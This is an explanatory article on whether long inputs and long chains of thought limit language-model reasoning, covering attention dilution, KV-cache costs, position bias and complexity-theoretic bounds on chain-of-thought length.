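# Long inputs and long chains of thought as possible limits on language-model reasoning

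## How a language model reads long inputs and reasons in text

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly they run as agents, which read files, issue commands and work on one task for hours. Two weaknesses have persisted as their use has grown. Models tend to use information less reliably as their input gets longer, and models that reason in writing before they answer often write far more than the problem needs. Researchers and commentators have proposed both as limits on how capable these systems can become. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the models work, mostly of what determines the amount of computation they use.

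### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, or four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, though the number of tokens in the same text varies with the model.

The context is everything available to a model when it produces the next token, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and its own reasoning. The context window is the largest context that a model accepts. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 with a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 15 pages, according to Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* listed a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, for all of the company's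 newer models. The effective context length is the longest context at which a model still does a given task about as well as on a short input, and it can be much shorter than the window.

### One step of attention

Nearly all of these models build on the transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, in which the network weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next step.

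For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what the current position is looking for, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that the position passes on. To process a new token, the network multiplies the token's query with the key of each token so far, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. That gives one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that all weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

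weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even the worst match gets some weight. Since the weights must sum to 1, every extra token takes a little from the others, an effect known as attention dilution. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over positions reduces resolution somewhat, and they ran several attention operations ("heads") side by side to counteract this. Current models use many heads. For example, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it repeats this weighting 5,120 times for every token.

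### What length costs

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the last of n tokens needs n. The total is n(n+1)/2, or about n²/2. Going from 128,000 tokens to 1,000,000 multiplies the length by 7.8 and the number of comparisons by 61, from about 8 billion to 500 billion in every head of every layer.

The computation that attention needs for long inputs hardly mattered in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues were translating single sentences. They pointed out that attention takes less computation than the older recurrent designs as long as the text has fewer tokens than the network's vectors have entries (512 in their base model). For very long inputs, they suggested letting each position attend only to nearby positions, and many later methods built on this idea.

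Lee (2025) writes in *Context rot* that processing ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times the computing power. This is right for attention but too high for the model as a whole, because the rest of the network does the same amount of work for each token regardless of its position. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the number of arithmetic operations for one new token as 2P + 4LHds, where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, d the vector length per head and s the number of tokens in the context so far. Only the second term grows with context length. With the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, the two terms are equal at about 53,000 tokens. Reading a million tokens instead of 128,000 then takes about 37 times as many operations, compared with the 61 times expected from the number of token pairs alone.

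Reading a prompt and writing an answer also load the hardware differently. *RetroInfer* (2025), which describes a system for serving long contexts, distinguishes two phases. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, it generates tokens one by one, and each needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing these every time, the software stores them in the KV (key-value) cache. The network writes each entry once and reads it again for every later token. The thousandth token of an answer therefore takes more work to generate than the first, because the cache has grown and the chip has to fetch all of it from memory.

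The cache can outgrow a chip's memory. By Singh's formula, Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes. For a single user on the newer B200, he calculates a top speed of 44 tokens a second at 128,000 tokens of context and 26 at 512,000. Singh, who works at Dell, derived these figures from specification sheets rather than measurements, so real speeds will be lower, but the linear growth of the cache follows directly from the formula, which other papers also give. The memory needed per token depends heavily on the model's design. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) puts the cache of an older 7-billion-parameter Llama at about 64 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. That is more than the model ten times its size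 needs, because in the larger model several heads share the same keys and values. Across the six models Singh compares, such design choices change the memory per token by a factor of up to 12, but the cache grows in proportion to length in all six.

Serving many users at once makes reading caches a larger share of the work, because the chip can read the model's weights once for the whole batch but must read a separate cache for each user. Singh calculates that with 32 users, reading the caches becomes more work than reading the weights once contexts pass 13,400 tokens.

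Now let a model write T tokens of reasoning after a prompt of n tokens. Each new token reads the n entries of the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, so the total number of cached entries read, per layer, is about

nT + T²/2

Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a chain of reasoning that someone manages to cut from 20,000 tokens to 10,000:

| | T = 20,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
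| Reads of the prompt (nT) | 2 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^8 |
| Reads of the model's own text (T²/2) | 2 × 10^8 | 0.5 × 10^8 |
| All attention reads | 4 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| Other work, in token-steps | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the chain cuts attention reads by more than 60% and the other per-token work by exactly half. For Llama-3-70B, the other work is the larger part at these lengths, so total arithmetic falls by about 53%. The reduction beyond half grows as chains get longer. Some estimates of computation leave out the T²/2 term. *MAPLE* (2025), a paper on prompts with very many examples, counts only the reads of the prompt, which is reasonable when the answer is one sentence. In the longer chain above, the missing term accounts for half of the attention reads.

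Prices only partly reflect this. Anthropic charges the same rate at any length for most of its million-token models, and a higher rate only for prompts above 100,000 tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI lists separate prices for short and long contexts.

### From prompted to trained reasoning

Why write out reasoning at all, if every token costs this much? The modern practice goes back to January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a small change to the prompt. The usual method was to show a model a few questions with their answers before the real question. Their eight examples also contained the steps in between. One of them concerns Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Where the standard example gave just the answer, 11, theirs first spelled out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 =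 11. (There were precursors: *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues.)

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. On problems that take a single step, it barely changed scores or slightly lowered them. Small models did worse with it because they wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense.

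Two control experiments help explain the gain. In one, the researchers had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra tokens to compute over but no content. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning. So in those models, at least, the benefit came from the content of the steps and from their coming before the answer. This fits how the model processes text. Once "6 tennis balls" is in the context, later attention steps can use it like any other text, and the network does not have to work out the whole problem in one pass.

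Prompted reasoning of this kind doesn't change the model's weights. The model imitates the examples, so its chains of thought are about as short as theirs, perhaps thirty tokens for the tennis-ball problem. Developers of reasoning models instead train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, and OpenAI's *o1* page describes it in those terms.

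*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training method in detail. For the first version, R1-Zero, the team had a base model write 16 attempts at each question. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was enclosed in the required markers. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. The team gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more alternative approaches. Late in training, the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, which suggests that the earlier limit had been cutting some chains short.

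Apart from that ceiling, the R1-Zero recipe did not penalize long responses. A right answer earned the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 3,000. A model trained this way probably won't always stop at the right moment, and the habit of continuing past it is called overthinking.

Users of current models can adjust the length of the reasoning with a setting called reasoning effort, which ranges from "none" to "xhigh" in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. The guide says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000.

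### A long chain is also a long input

A model's reasoning tokens go into the same context as the prompt. By the end of a 20,000-token chain of thought on a 10,000-token prompt, the model is working from 30,000 tokens, two thirds of which it wrote itself, including any mistakes. If models use long inputs less reliably than short ones, long reasoning makes the context harder for the model to use.

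Whether the reasoning stays in the context after a turn depends on the product. Anthropic's newer models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older ones dropped it. According to OpenAI's guide as of mid-2026, reasoning is discarded between turns, but developers are advised to pass it back during a series of tool calls, which is most of what an agent does. When the context window fills up, a common solution is compaction, which replaces old history, including any reasoning, with a summary.

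The popular name for the long-input problem, "context rot", started from this overlap. On 18 June 2025 a Hacker News user called Workaccount2 complained that models "poison their own context" and suggested the term for the way quality drops as a context fills with distractions and dead ends. The user wrote that with Gemini 2.5 the drop began to show at around 100,000 tokens. Willison (2025) saved the comment on his blog. Less than four weeks later the database company Chroma took up the phrase for a technical report, *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models on simple tasks while varying the length of the input. hamel.dev's *P6* (2025) credits Kelly Hong of Chroma with coining the phrase, but the comment is older. The comment was chiefly about clutter that a model produces itself, whereas Chroma studied long inputs in general, and Anthropic's documentation now uses the phrase in Chroma's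 broader sense.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Lee suspects that models will "relatively soon" run into "fundamental limitations" of attention. His evidence is that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the context length, and that the models of 2025 did worse on long inputs. Both points are sound, but neither shows that there is something models cannot do. Much of the disagreement about long contexts and long reasoning comes from people using one word for three different things.

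A limit can be a task that no model of a given kind can do, regardless of its size or training. Only a proof can establish such a limit, and the proof holds only for models that meet its assumptions. A limit can also be an amount of computation that grows with the difficulty of the task, as with the n²/2 comparisons. A model can process a million tokens if someone pays for the computation, and what counts as too expensive changes with chips, prices and the value of the task. A third kind of limit is a defect that engineering can remove. The window of 8,192 tokens looked like a hard boundary to anyone who pasted a long report into ChatGPT in 2022, but engineers removed it within two years.

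The evidence on both problems can be sorted by these three meanings, but it is easy to misclassify a result. A model's failure on a test at 500,000 tokens could be any of the three. The failure was a defect if the model's successor passes the same test with the same architecture, and a cost if the successor passes only by using ten times the computation.

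## What mathematics says about attention over long inputs

Attention dilution is the strongest candidate for a strict limit, because there is a proof that it must happen. To find one sentence in a long report, a model needs at least one attention head to put a large share of its weight on that sentence, however much other text there is. The practical question is how long the input must be before dilution causes errors.

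### The dilution theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax attention cannot stay focused on a fixed number of tokens as the input grows without end. The core of the proof takes two lines. Suppose that all scores in a head lie between a lower bound m and an upper bound M, regardless of the length of the input. In the softmax fraction, the numerator is then at most e^M. The denominator is a sum of n terms, so it is at least n·e^m. This gives

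weight of any token ≤ e^δ / n, where δ = M − m

The spread δ is a constant, so all weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, including that of the most relevant token. (Some versions of softmax first divide the scores by a "temperature". A lower temperature widens the spread, but it remains a constant.)

The theorem requires attention scores to be bounded, as they are in a standard transformer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many different vectors can enter the first layer. The feedforward parts of the network are continuous functions, which turn a closed and bounded set of vectors into another closed and bounded set. Attention outputs a weighted average, which cannot lie outside the range of the vectors being averaged. The vectors in every layer therefore have a maximum magnitude that doesn't depend on the length of the input, and so does the score, which is the product of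 a query and a key. This means the theorem covers every head that attends to the whole input, in every layer, but not a head that sees only the latest 1,000 tokens, because for that head n stops growing at 1,000.

An earlier paper, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), proved a related proposition for a single layer. It assumed, rather than derived, that the vectors entering the layer have length at most 1 and that the combined query and key matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor σ. Scores then lie between −σ and σ, and the top weight among n tokens cannot exceed e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + n − 1). Once n reaches the order of e^(2σ), a substantial share of the weight goes to other tokens.

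Veličković and colleagues also produced the effect in a very small network with one attention head. They trained it to find the largest of up to 16 items and report which of ten classes it belonged to. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is little better than guessing. The head's attention weights spread out as the number of items grew. The test is harsh because the training inputs never exceeded 16 items, whereas developers of long-context models train on long inputs.

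### One relevant token among a million

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. One relevant token scores Δ above all the others, and the n − 1 others have equal scores. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

This is the most favourable case in Liu and colleagues' proposition, with Δ = 2σ. The gap must be Δ = ln(9(n − 1)) to hold the weight at 0.9.

| Tokens in the context | Weight when Δ = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
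|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 14.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.0 |

In the middle column, a head that works almost perfectly at 1,000 tokens has practically lost the relevant token at a million. The right-hand column is much less alarming, because an input a thousand times longer needs a score gap only 6.9 points wider, and each doubling of the length adds 0.69. Both columns illustrate the same theorem, and which one better describes a real model depends on whether its score gaps stay fixed or widen as the input grows.

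### Why the remedy is a logarithm

One way to widen the gaps is to multiply all scores by something that grows with n. For large n, the required gap is ln n plus a constant, which suggests the multiplier. Suppose the trained network gives the relevant token a lead of a, whatever the length of the input. Multiplying every score by s·ln n, where s is some constant, turns the lead into s·a·ln n. Since e^(s·a·ln n) is the same as n^(sa), the weight becomes

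n^(sa) / (n^(sa) + n − 1)

The weight now depends on whether the power of n in the numerator grows faster than the plain n in the denominator. As the input grows, the weight approaches 1 if sa is greater than 1 and 0 if sa is less than 1. A token therefore keeps its weight at any length if its lead a is more than 1/s. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposed this change under the name SSMax, with a separate s that each head learns in training.

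Suppose s is 1/ln 1000, or about 0.145, so that the scaling changes nothing at 1,000 tokens. A lead of 10 then becomes 17 at 128,000 tokens and 20 at a million, and the weight stays above 0.99 at both lengths. But a lead below 1/s, which is 6.9 here, still loses weight as the input grows. With a lead of 5, the weight drops from 0.13 at 1,000 tokens to 0.02 at a million.

A constant multiplier would also work for very long inputs. Doubling every score would keep the weight of the token with a lead of 10 above 0.9 for inputs of up to about 54 million tokens. But it would also double the scores on inputs of 100 tokens, pushing heads that need to blend several tokens towards attending to only one.

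Nakanishi also had experimental support for the logarithm. He let a 162-million-parameter model learn a multiplier for each length from 1 to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, repeated this with separate multipliers for each head. The heads differed a good deal, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

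Theorists have also derived several multipliers. Log n follows from assuming that all competing tokens trail the top score by about the same amount. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived it in such a model, with all tokens roughly equally far apart. They also showed that √(log n) is enough if the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, because the highest of n draws already rises as n grows.

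In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead scattered the keys at random over a sphere in d dimensions. As the input gets longer, the nearest competing keys get closer to the query. If scores are multiplied by β, softmax barely separates keys whose original scores differ by less than 1/β. These keys lie within a radius of about 1/√β around the query, and for an input of n tokens their expected number is about n·β^(−(d−1)/2). Keeping that number near one requires β to grow as n^(2/(d−1)). This eventually outgrows any logarithm, but sometimes only when n is extremely large. For vectors with 128 entries, going from 1,000 tokens to a million requires a multiplier only 1.1 times as large, while the logarithm doubles. If the keys occupy a ten-dimensional surface, the multiplier has to be four times as large.

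Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found the general rule behind these results. The right multiplier depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. The content of a long input therefore matters as much as its length. If a hundred near-matches each score 3 points below the right token, that token gets a weight of 0.17, even if the rest of the text gets none.

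Some developers already scale attention in this way. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen models multiply scores by log n, and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses (log n)². Because the multiplier keeps growing, the scores are no longer bounded, and the dilution theorem doesn't apply to these models. Vasylenko and colleagues instead replace softmax with entmax, a function that gives a weight of exactly zero to any token that scores below a threshold. Adding an irrelevant token to the input can then leave all the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax. Experiments are needed to show how well these changes work in trained models.

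### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant. A head that matches opening and closing brackets, for example, has nothing to match in a text without brackets, but it must still output a weighted average of value vectors. Trained transformers commonly handle this with an attention sink, a token that receives a high score from almost every query and has a value vector close to zero, so weight placed on it adds almost nothing to the output. The sink is usually the first token of the input, which is the only one visible from every position. Veličković and colleagues list sinks among the mechanisms identified inside large transformers.

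Because of sinks, a large attention weight doesn't by itself show that a token matters. Dilution can also cause harm by weakening the sinks. Like any other token, a sink keeps a large weight only if its score is far enough above the others. With a gap of 10, it receives 96% of the weight at 1,000 tokens but only 2% at a million, and the remaining 98% is spread across the rest of the text. A head that contributed almost nothing on short inputs would then add noise on long ones. This follows from the formula, but it will only happen in a real model if the sink's gap is that small.

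### Position bias

Dilution treats all positions alike. Two other parts of the design favour some positions over others, and they pull in opposite directions.

The rule that tokens attend only backwards favours the start of the input. Suppose that every token in a 1,000-token input attends equally to itself and to everything before it. After one layer, the last token carries an equal share, 0.001, of every position. In the second layer it averages over tokens that are already averages, and the first token is part of all of them. The share of position j is now

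(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

or 0.0075 for the first token, 0.0007 for the 500th and 0.000001 for the last. Real heads do not attend equally, and transformers also pass each token's own content straight up through residual connections, so the actual shares will look different. But the tendency towards early positions is present before any training. Training may add to it. Liu and colleagues found small models that wrongly relied on early positions. Their tentative explanation is that early tokens are visible from more positions, so training rewards attention to them more often.

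Position encodings, which give the network each token's position, can favour the end of the input instead. A method called ALiBi subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens. If it subtracts 0.01 per token, a relevant token 1,000 positions back loses 10 points, which cancels the whole lead in the worked example. The scores have no lower bound, so the dilution theorem does not apply. With equal content everywhere, the newest token keeps a weight of about 1% however long the input gets, but distant text gets almost no weight. RoPE, the encoding in Llama models, instead rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so the scores stay bounded and dilution continues.

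Position can overwhelm content in a simpler encoding. Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which one entry of each token's vector is its position number divided by a constant. The attention score then contains a term proportional to the product of the two tokens' positions, and on long inputs this term outgrows the terms that depend on the words. They proved that the model can handle the task they studied at every length only if this term's coefficient is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve. In one test, they gave a model trained on sequences of 500 symbols a sequence of more than 800. Towards the end, its attention was not diluted but shifted entirely from the right symbol to recent, irrelevant ones.

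Masking and position encoding pull attention in opposite directions, which would fit the U-shaped accuracy curve found in experiments, although neither argument predicts the curve's exact shape. Dilution and position also seem to be separate obstacles in practice. In the experiments in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), SSMax improved retrieval on long inputs with almost every position encoding, but the results still differed between encodings.

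### Merging of token representations

If every token's output is an average over nearly the same set of tokens, the outputs come to resemble each other. Chen and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens in a model where all tokens start at the same angle to each other. The attention scores in this model are the dot products of the normalized token vectors, multiplied by γ·log n, where n is the number of tokens. For tokens 60 degrees apart, the critical value of γ is 2. Below it, a single layer without residual connections merges all tokens into one direction as n goes to infinity. With residual connections of typical strength, the angle still shrinks from 60 to 37 degrees. Above the critical value, the angles do not change, but each token attends only to itself and receives no information from the others.

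The calculation covers one layer, with no feedforward network and no learned matrices, so repeating it eighty times would not describe Llama-3-70B, which has eighty layers. Veličković and colleagues point out that in models that attend only backwards, or that have residual connections, tokens don't all converge to the average, and later layers can amplify the differences that remain.

Rounding limits this. If a head averages over a zero followed by 999 ones, the result is 0.999, and adding another one raises it by about one millionth. The 16-bit number formats most models use can't represent a difference that small near 1, so the two inputs get the same representation. No later layer can then distinguish them, and a model that counted this way would miscount. Vasylenko and colleagues cite a more general 2024 result by Barbero and colleagues, called representational collapse. For certain inputs,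 the change that one extra token makes to the final representation tends to zero as the input grows. Vasylenko and colleagues also discuss a related training problem called over-squashing. With L layers, a distant token's influence spreads over roughly n^L paths, and the training signal along them fades. In their eight-layer network, which had to copy information over long distances, the signal fell sharply with length under softmax but much less under entmax.

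### From theorem to failure

These results don't prove that a particular model will fail at a particular length, because the theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity, and a model with a million-token window processes at most a million tokens. For any fixed window, some gap is large enough, and a gap of 16 suffices at a million tokens.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head of two of Google's open Gemma models, using about 4,000 tokens of code as input. The average spread was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one, but single heads reached 14.8 and 32.7 respectively. If these spreads are the most that the heads can produce, the theorem implies that all weights must fall below 1% at about 30,000 tokens for a head with the smaller model's average spread, and at more than 10^16 tokens for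 the most extreme head in the larger model. The spread is an upper limit on the gap Δ, since most tokens score above the minimum, so weights will often shrink sooner. These lengths differ so much between heads that the theorem is of little use without measurements.

More recent measurements also suggest that sharp attention is common. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) examined the open Pythia and OLMo models and found that heads in later layers concentrate their weight strongly, some of them almost completely. It also found inputs on which the two top scores nearly tie. A head then splits its weight between the two, whatever the input's length, and only an enormous multiplier would separate them.

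The score margin needed to offset crowding in the softmax grows only logarithmically, rising by 7 points when the input becomes a thousand times longer. This slow growth makes the strongest claims about dilution hard to accept. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts crowding and the growing margin it requires among the limits that scale cannot overcome.

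Liu and colleagues noted that a head may still give the right output when its attention is badly diluted. In their task, the input is a series of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and at each "read" the model must give the most recently written bit. Suppose a head puts 2% of its weight on that bit and 98% on bits marked "ignore". If its value matrix maps the ignored bits to zero, the output is the written bit's vector at a fiftieth of its normal length. Layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can restore the length. The answer then stays correct as long as the number of writes is limited.

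In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) tested whether layer normalization could maintain performance on long inputs, using transformers they built by hand for two simple tasks on strings of symbols. Without layer normalization, the models' outputs became almost uninformative as the strings grew. With it, performance still declined, but less. When Chiang and Cholak also set to zero the small constant that implementations usually add to avoid dividing by zero, performance no longer depended on length.

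Veličković and colleagues proved that dilution causes errors in a different task. Their network has to report the largest item in a set, and any item could turn out to be the largest, so the value matrix can't discard the others in advance. Once the weight of the largest item falls below the rounding error, the network can't distinguish an input with one large item from an input without any. The contrast with the written bit suggests that dilution may do no harm when each irrelevant token can be recognized as irrelevant on its own, but that it matters when the model has to compare the irrelevant text with the rest of the input, because that text then contributes to the output.

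Preventing dilution does not guarantee correct answers either. Liu and colleagues trained some models with a penalty on spread-out attention. Errors fell by a factor of about ten but never reached zero, and some single-head models learned to put nearly all their attention weight on the wrong position.

Suppose a model with a million-token window misses a fact in a long report. An attention head may have had a score gap of 10 when it needed 16. A hundred similar passages may have drawn attention away from the right one, or the position encoding may have shifted attention elsewhere. The theorem is compatible with all three explanations. To determine which is correct, researchers would have to measure score gaps and value vectors inside the model at that length, which requires access to the weights. Companies don't release the weights of the leading closed models, so outsiders have to rely on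 how those models behave.

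## What mathematics says about how many reasoning steps are needed

For some problems, there are proofs that a reasoning model could not reach the same answer with a shorter chain of thought, so the complaint that these models write too much is not always right. The proofs start from the fact that a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is.

### How much one pass can do

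Each layer uses only what the layer below it has computed. In Llama-3-70B, information from the prompt can pass through at most 80 rounds of attention, one per layer, before the model produces the next token. A longer input gives every layer more tokens to process in parallel but adds no layers. To do more work in sequence, the model has to produce a token and read it back in, which starts another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T reasoning steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute.

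Theorists compare a single pass through a transformer to a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, but each layer can hold a very large number of gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates test whether most of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, add and multiply, but they probably can't track five cups through a long series of shuffles, where each shuffle applies to the result of the one before. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

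This argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length and which can solve the cup problem. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, the argument does not rule out a solution in one pass.

Without relying on such conjectures, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that a model with L layers must be very wide to apply L functions in turn, each to the result of the last. They also proved that a single layer with a chain of thought can do this with few parameters. The theorem has little bearing on real models, though. For a two-layer network with Llama-3-70B's number of attention heads, vector lengths and 16-bit precision, its conditions hold only for inputs longer than about 10^1310 tokens.

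Experiments show the effect at much shorter lengths. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements and inputs of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved the problem at every length. When the researchers erased this chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without a chain did well on short inputs, and those with more layers handled longer inputs before their accuracy collapsed. So the length at which one pass stops being enough depends on the model, and a network with 80 layers should handle longer inputs without a chain than one with four.

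He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME and on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those models needed a chain, but the result doesn't show that they needed all of it.

### What a longer chain makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the set of solvable problems grows with the length of the chain. They had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one reasoning token for each step of the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. Together the two simulations give this ladder:

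| Reasoning steps | What the model can do | What it still cannot do | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Simulate every finite-state machine | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more | Decide whether a path connects two nodes in any directed graph | L ≠ NL |
| About n | Simulate every finite-state machine | Recognize every context-free language | No method does so in roughly n² time |
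| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Anything outside P | None |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Context-free languages have nested structure, such as matched brackets. L contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, and NL is the same except that the machine may also guess. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n.

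For an input of 100,000 tokens, log n is about 17 and n² is 10 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps, and they consider the polynomial row mostly impractical, so the linear row is the one that describes chains people can run.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that raising any budget of at least n steps to a slightly higher power, for example from n to n^1.01, makes more problems solvable. The two simulations, combined with the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, show only that more problems can be solved in t⁹ steps than in t. To get the finer result, Le and colleagues padded inputs with blank symbols, so that a large budget for the original input becomes a small one for the padded input. If two neighbouring budgets had the same power, padding would extend that equality to larger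 and larger budgets until it contradicted the coarser separation. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but it doesn't identify the harder problem, and padding fails for budgets below n.

### How short a chain can get

These results mostly show that a chain of some length is enough. It is harder to prove that no shorter chain would work, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified transformer that uses hard attention. Each head in such a model puts all its weight on the single highest-scoring token, which is the opposite extreme from dilution.

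The proof shows that a small share of the input bits, say 10%, can always be fixed in a way that draws the attention heads away from most of the others. Every value inside the network then depends on at most c input bits, where c does not grow with the input length n. A chain of thought much shorter than n therefore depends on few of the remaining bits, and fixing those too determines the whole chain and the answer. But the parity of a string, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s, is not determined until every bit is fixed, so the chain for parity must grow in proportion to n. The argument does not rule out a short chain for checking whether all bits are 1, because a single 0 determines the answer and one attention head can find it.

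Amiri and colleagues obtained the same bound for the median of n numbers and for the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers. For deciding whether one node can reach another in a directed graph without cycles, the chain needs on the order of |E| log |V| steps, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes, which is about the number of bits needed to write the graph down. They also constructed chains that match each bound to within a logarithmic factor. For multiplication, a method based on the Fourier transform takes on the order of n log n steps, against n² for the school method, so a better algorithm can shorten the chain far more than terse wording can.

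Filler cannot replace the reasoning steps either. Under hard attention, a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any power of the input length n to solve parity. This fits the control experiment of Wei and colleagues, in which models did about as well when they wrote a row of dots as when they wrote no reasoning.

### The parity of eight bits

Take the string 10110110. The standard chain records the parity of everything read so far:

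| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next input bit. The last entry is 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

A reasoning model might add other text around these eight entries, such as restating the question, remarking that the count is going well, or writing "Wait, let me check that again" and repeating all eight entries. No step in the original chain uses this added text, so removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

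Removing entries, by contrast, makes the remaining steps harder. Without the entry at position 5, the next one has to combine the entry at position 4 with two input bits. One pass can handle that, but each further deletion leaves more bits for the remaining steps to cover, until a single step has to find the parity of the whole string. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every k-th entry of the chain, and the models succeeded up to a k of about 3. With k at 3, eight bits need three entries and 500 bits need 167. A larger model might manage a larger k, but its chain would still grow with the string.

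### Limited information flow

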